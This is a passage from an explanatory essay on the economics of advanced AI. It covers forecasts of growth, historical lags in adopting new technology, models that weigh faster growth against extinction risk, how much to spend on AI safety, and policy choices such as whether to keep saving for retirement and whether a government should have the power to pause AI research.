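- **Slow:** AI assists people and can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI is better than people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and AI researchers can finish years of research in months or even days.

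In the scenarios, AI counted as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable as people are today. The scenarios didn't specify how widely firms would use AI, so participants had to judge that for themselves. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

The table gives each group's median forecast for annual growth of US GDP, first overall and then assuming the rapid scenario.

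| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The rapid scenario is close to an intelligence explosion, yet no group's median forecast was close to 30% growth. Economists expected TFP to grow by 2.5% a year in the late 2040s in that scenario, compared with 1.5% overall. Many expected slow adoption and pointed to the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity. Others mentioned an ageing population or shortages of energy and chips. Economists were also much less certain about the rapid scenario. The typical economist expected growth of 1 to 7% in the late 2040s, with a 10% chance that it would be below that range and a 10% chance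 that it would be above.

Karger and colleagues calculate that economists disagree about the long run mostly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025. If Karger and colleagues are right, better AI models alone won't resolve the disagreement, and evidence on adoption and bottlenecks would be more useful.

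These forecasts deserve less trust than ordinary economic forecasts. Nobody has experienced the rapid scenario, so even superforecasters have no track record in predicting its effects. Only about 3% of the invited experts finished the survey, which took eight hours on average. Depending on the question, 11% to 21% of economists gave overall forecasts too certain to be consistent with their own answers about the rapid scenario. The scenarios stop in 2030, so forecasts for the late 2040s also depend on what each respondent assumed about AI after 2030.

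### What can history show about delay?

Past technologies are most useful for finding out what causes delays. There are too few of them to give a typical length.

Paul David wrote about electrification in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when many economists wondered why computers hadn't raised productivity. Public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but by 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They took about two more decades to supply half of it, and the large gains in manufacturing productivity came in the 1920s.

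Older factories used shafts and belts to carry power from one steam engine to every machine. Replacing the engine with a large electric motor saved little. The bigger gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which let firms arrange machines in the order of the work and use lighter, single-storey buildings. Many firms had little reason to do this until their old buildings and equipment wore out.

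If the technology had improved itself, this delay might have been somewhat shorter. AI could help firms redesign their work, though buildings would still take just as long to wear out. But fast improvement could also make firms wait longer, because a firm that reorganises around today's AI may have to do it again in a year, while a motor bought in 1900 was still useful in 1920. By the time most firms adopted AI, it could be far better than the version they first considered, so a long delay wouldn't necessarily mean a small effect.

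In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen reports that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, during the Industrial Revolution, while real wages rose by only 12%. After 1840, wages grew at least as fast as output per worker.

In Allen's explanation, the new technology needed a lot of capital, which was scarce and hard to replace with labour. Profits therefore took a growing share of income. Owners saved and invested part of those profits until there was enough capital for wages to rise along with productivity. Population growth and the wars with France may also have held wages down.

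The British case shows that wages can lag behind output for longer than a working life, but not that they always catch up. British wages caught up because the new machines still needed workers, so more capital made labour more valuable. With AI that improved itself, the outcome would depend, as in Korinek and Suh's model, on whether people built machines fast enough to keep up with automation. If so, wages could catch up much sooner than in Britain.

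## How should people choose when several growth models might be right?

Suppose someone gives an 80% chance to growth of 2% a year for the next twenty years and a 20% chance to growth of 20%. Income ends up 1.5 times today's level in the slow case and 38 times in the fast one. The average, weighted by those chances, is 8.9 times today's income, which isn't close to what either model predicts. Averaging the growth rates instead gives 5.6% a year, or 3.0 times today's income, so it isn't clear which average to use.

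Average income is also a poor guide because an extra dollar is worth less to someone who is already rich. How much less depends on γ, the parameter from the interest-rate formula, which economists also call relative risk aversion. When γ is 2, doubling consumption cuts the value of another dollar to a quarter, instead of a half as when γ is 1 (logarithmic utility). For each γ, some guaranteed income would be exactly as good as the gamble:

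| Value of extra income | Equally good sure income, 20% chance of fast growth | The same, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Every dollar counts the same (γ = 0) | 8.9 | 19.9 |
| γ = 1 | 2.8 | 7.5 |
| γ = 2 | 1.8 | 2.9 |

With γ at 2, the growth rate in the fast case hardly matters. If the fast case has a 20% chance, making everybody infinitely rich in it would raise the equally good income only from 1.84 to 1.86.

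This also affects which future to prepare for. An extra dollar in twenty years helps most if growth has been slow. With the original 80/20 weights and γ at 1, the slow case accounts for about 99% of that dollar's expected benefit.

### How much risk of extinction is faster growth worth?

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, applies the same reasoning to a choice between faster growth and survival. The figures below come from the 2023 working paper. An AI system makes consumption grow at a rate g, but each year of using it brings a probability δ of human extinction. (In Solow's model, δ was depreciation.)

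A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, judging by what people will pay to avoid small risks. That is about six times average consumption, so the value of a year of life, v, is 6. If δ is 1%, running the system for another year costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption. If g is 10%, it brings a gain of 10%, so the risk is worth taking. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable, and they should switch the system off when

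v = g/δ

With these numbers, that happens when v reaches 10:

| γ | Years of use | Consumption at the end (today = 1) | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

The answers differ so much because v rises slowly with income when γ is 1 and quickly when γ is higher. If δ is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so nobody with average consumption should switch the system on. Jones says both values of δ are made up.

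Poorer people might choose differently. If γ is 2, a person who consumes half the average has a v of 2.5, so the system would be worth using for a while even at a yearly risk of 2%.

In a second version of the model, people face the whole risk at once when they adopt the technology. The table shows the largest risk worth taking:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
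|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Longer lives change the answer because their value doesn't fall as people get richer. Cutting the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5% raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Part of the benefit comes from counting more people, since Jones keeps the birth rate fixed and fewer deaths make the population grow faster.

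Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI reduces mortality. If AI brings infinite consumption but no medical progress, lower discounting reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% with γ at 2. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises it from 30% to 91%.

### Objections to Jones's numbers

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how large a one-off risk is worth taking for growth of 30%. With a discount rate of 3%, they get 45% when γ is 1, 0.28% when it is 1.5 and about 0.001% when it is 2. (Their text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, which doesn't match their table.)

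Their last figure is thousands of times smaller than Jones's, mainly because they assume that life today is already close to as good as income can make it. Their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life would be no better than death. With γ at 2, people already have 99.998% of the well-being that any income could bring, compared with 86% in Jones's version, which leaves much more to gain. The acceptable risk therefore depends on how much better an unimaginably rich life would be than an ordinary life today, which cannot be determined from market data.

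Growiec and Prettner also doubt that people's attitudes to saving and ordinary risks show how they feel about extinction. In Jones's model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and he accepts that many would disagree. A few company or government leaders who are unusually willing to take risks might also end up making the choice.

The first version of Jones's model also assumes no growth without AI, which makes AI look more valuable. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (2024) adds ordinary growth of 2%. In one case, this cuts the optimal time to use AI from 37 years to 15.

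### How much should a country spend to reduce the risk?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes the development of AI as given and asks how much people should pay to make it safer, even if they care only about themselves. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person.

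Jones's main example has a 1% risk of extinction in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. In the model, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with other values. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year across the runs. It was at least 1% in 65% of them and zero in 33%.

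These recommendations look too high, even on Jones's assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person. This lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million. The March 2025 version appears to count the benefit in years of consumption but the cost in ten-year periods, which makes spending look ten times as worthwhile as it is.

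With this correction, optimal spending in the main example is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk is above about 2.4%. At a risk of 5%, the lower of two median estimates that Jones quotes from a survey of AI researchers, optimal spending is about 8% of GDP a year. At a risk of 1%, it is about 5% of GDP a year if people care about one future generation as well as themselves.

So the case for large spending holds if the risk is a few per cent, but not for every risk worth worrying about. Shulman and Thornley also argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes, without any appeal to the distant future. The weakest input is the estimate of how much safety the money would buy. Jones compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk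 of about 0.3%. But people knew that staying apart would slow the virus, while nobody knows how much AI risk a year's GDP spent on safety research would remove.

### Preparing for the worst plausible model

All these calculations need a probability for each outcome. The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed a method called robust control for people who don't fully trust their probabilities. Someone using it starts with the model they consider best, lists other models that are hard to distinguish from it with the available data, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across these models.

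Suppose policy A is worth 10 if growth stays ordinary and nothing if it explodes, while policy B is worth 7 if growth stays ordinary and 6 if it explodes. With an 80% chance of ordinary growth, A is worth 8.0 on average and B is worth 6.8. But if the chance of an explosion could plausibly be as high as 50%, A might be worth only 5 on average, while B would still be worth 6.5. Someone using robust control would choose B.

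The method works best for small errors in a model that is roughly right. A central bank can use it to set interest rates when it is unsure how strongly spending will respond. It is harder to apply here because models of steady and explosive growth can fit the past equally well and differ only about the future. Past data therefore can't show which models are too far-fetched to include, so the answer depends on who draws up the list. It can also be impossible to avoid the worst case, since one model might have AI killing everyone while another has people dying in a pandemic that AI could have stopped.

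### When extreme outcomes dominate

Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that very unlikely disasters can dominate an expected value when the harm grows at least as fast as the probability shrinks.

With γ at 2, cutting consumption to a tenth of its present level does about 9 units of harm, and cutting it to a hundredth does about 99. Suppose the first disaster has a 1% chance, and each further tenfold fall in consumption is a tenth as likely as the last. Each disaster then adds about 0.1 to the expected harm, so the sum grows without limit. If each were instead a hundredth as likely as the last, the whole sum would be about 0.1.

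Weitzman thought such slowly shrinking probabilities arise naturally when people have little data about extremes, as is the case with AI. But an infinite expected loss doesn't help people make decisions, because it would justify giving up nearly everything to make one disaster slightly less likely, and people face several possible disasters at once. William Nordhaus objected that the result holds only under special assumptions about probabilities and preferences.

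Putting a limit on the harm removes the infinity, but the answer then depends on that limit. Jones's model has a limit because it treats extinction as the loss of a finite number of valuable lives. Weitzman's argument is a good reason to check whether one extreme outcome determines the result of a calculation, but we can't use it to work out how much to pay to avoid that outcome.

### The value of being able to wait

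If a choice is hard to undo, waiting can be better even when acting now looks good on average. Suppose a new AI system has a 90% chance of being safe, in which case using it is worth 100, and a 10% chance of doing permanent damage of 500. Using it now is worth 90 − 50 = 40 on average. Waiting a year reduces the benefit of a safe system to 90, but if testing during that year shows whether the system is safe, waiting is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81 on average.

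Economists call the gain from keeping a choice open its option value. This gain depends on what people learn while they wait. In this example, waiting is better only if testing catches more than 18% of dangerous systems. Jones cites a model by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in which it can be best to delay adopting a powerful technology if its damage is partly irreversible.

Delay can also do irreversible harm. If AI would halve the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, waiting ten years would mean the deaths of about 5% of the population who would otherwise have survived that decade. If we count only deaths, the delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 5 percentage points to be worthwhile.

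Houlden considers a six-month pause before using AI that brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction. If the pause lowers that risk by a twentieth or a tenth, its effect on the value of the future ranges from a loss of about 0.4% to a gain of 3.3%. The pause causes a loss in most of his cases, and a gain only when γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls by a tenth.

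People also disagree about how much time there is to learn. According to Princeton's summary of Jones and Tonetti's seminar, humanity may have time to deal with inequality and existential risk if weak links delay explosive growth by 75 years. But Jones warns elsewhere that weak links may bring the dangers forward while delaying the benefits. An AI that is superhuman only at software engineering can't run the whole economy, but someone could use it to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

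### Policies that wait for evidence

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare policies now and activate them as evidence arrives, because an intelligence explosion would move faster than ordinary lawmaking. To start, companies would report how far they have automated their research, and outside auditors might test AI systems before the companies use them internally.

If the evidence became more worrying, governments could also make safety measures a condition of continuing development, limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period, or pause particular research workloads in data centres. The proposals include emergency plans for mass unemployment, international conflict and loss of control over AI, and methods for checking that countries keep any agreement to slow down.

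Chan and colleagues leave the thresholds open, and choosing them is hard. Suppose a warning sign appears 90% of the time when very rapid progress is coming and 10% of the time when it isn't. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave their rapid scenario an average probability of 14%. The sign would raise that to 59%, so about two in five alarms would be false. A second, independent sign that is equally reliable would raise it to 93%. It makes sense to respond to the first sign with a cheap, reversible measure, such as an audit, and to save costly measures for the second.

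The best economic policy can also depend on which future occurs. In *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (2023), Korinek advised governments to prepare for several scenarios instead of planning for only one. In *Steering Technological Progress*, he and Joseph Stiglitz find that encouraging inventions that raise demand for labour becomes more useful as technology starts to reduce wages. Beyond some point, labour matters so little that redistributing income works better. A government permanently committed to either policy would have the wrong one in some futures.

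Some policies adjust without a separate trigger. A benefit that replaces half the wages of people who lose their jobs costs about 3% of GDP if a tenth of workers need it, and almost nothing if nobody does. A payment to everyone costs the same whether or not jobs disappear, though it also reaches people whose wages have fallen. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, experts strongly favoured targeted measures such as retraining, while the public also supported a job guarantee and a universal basic income.

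### Should a couple stop saving for retirement?

A couple who expect AI to make everyone rich might wonder why they should keep paying into a pension. Suppose they earn 100 a year, have twenty years left to work and expect to spend another twenty retired. The state will then pay them 40 a year. If they save 10 a year while working and earn 4% after inflation, they will have 62 a year in retirement.

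Saving is worthwhile for people who think the chance they will need the money is above about 13% if γ is 2, or 24% if γ is 1. So even if they are 75% sure that AI will either make everyone rich or kill everyone, saving is still worthwhile. Robust control also favors saving, because people would need their savings most if AI made the owners of capital rich while wages collapsed.

It is also easier to stop saving later than to catch up. If they save for five years and AI then makes them rich, they will have lived on 90 a year instead of 100 and will still have the savings. If they stop for five years and growth stays ordinary, they will have to save about 15 a year for the next fifteen years to reach the same pension. They can wait to cut their saving until their own income or wealth has risen, without deciding which growth model is right.

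### Should a government be able to pause AI research?

A government faces a similar choice about whether to create a legal power to pause automated AI research. Creating the power commits the government to much less than using it, and without the power, the government may not be able to wait for more evidence. Chan and colleagues warn that it may be too late to act once an intelligence explosion begins.

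Jones's rule gives a rough test of whether to pause AI. If AI would otherwise raise growth from 2% to 20%, a six-month pause lowers consumption by about 9%. If a year of life is worth six years' consumption, the pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 9/6 = 1.5 percentage points. This assumes that the economy never makes up the lost output. If it would reach the same level six months later and then stop growing, a much smaller reduction in risk would justify the pause.

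The worst outcome of creating the power would be that a government abuses it. Chan and colleagues give the example of a government that slows research at every company except a favoured one. The law could reduce this danger by applying the same threshold to all companies, requiring two independent warning signs and ending each pause after six months unless the legislature votes to extend it. But those limits would make the power less useful in an emergency, since a fast explosion might be under way before the second sign appeared.
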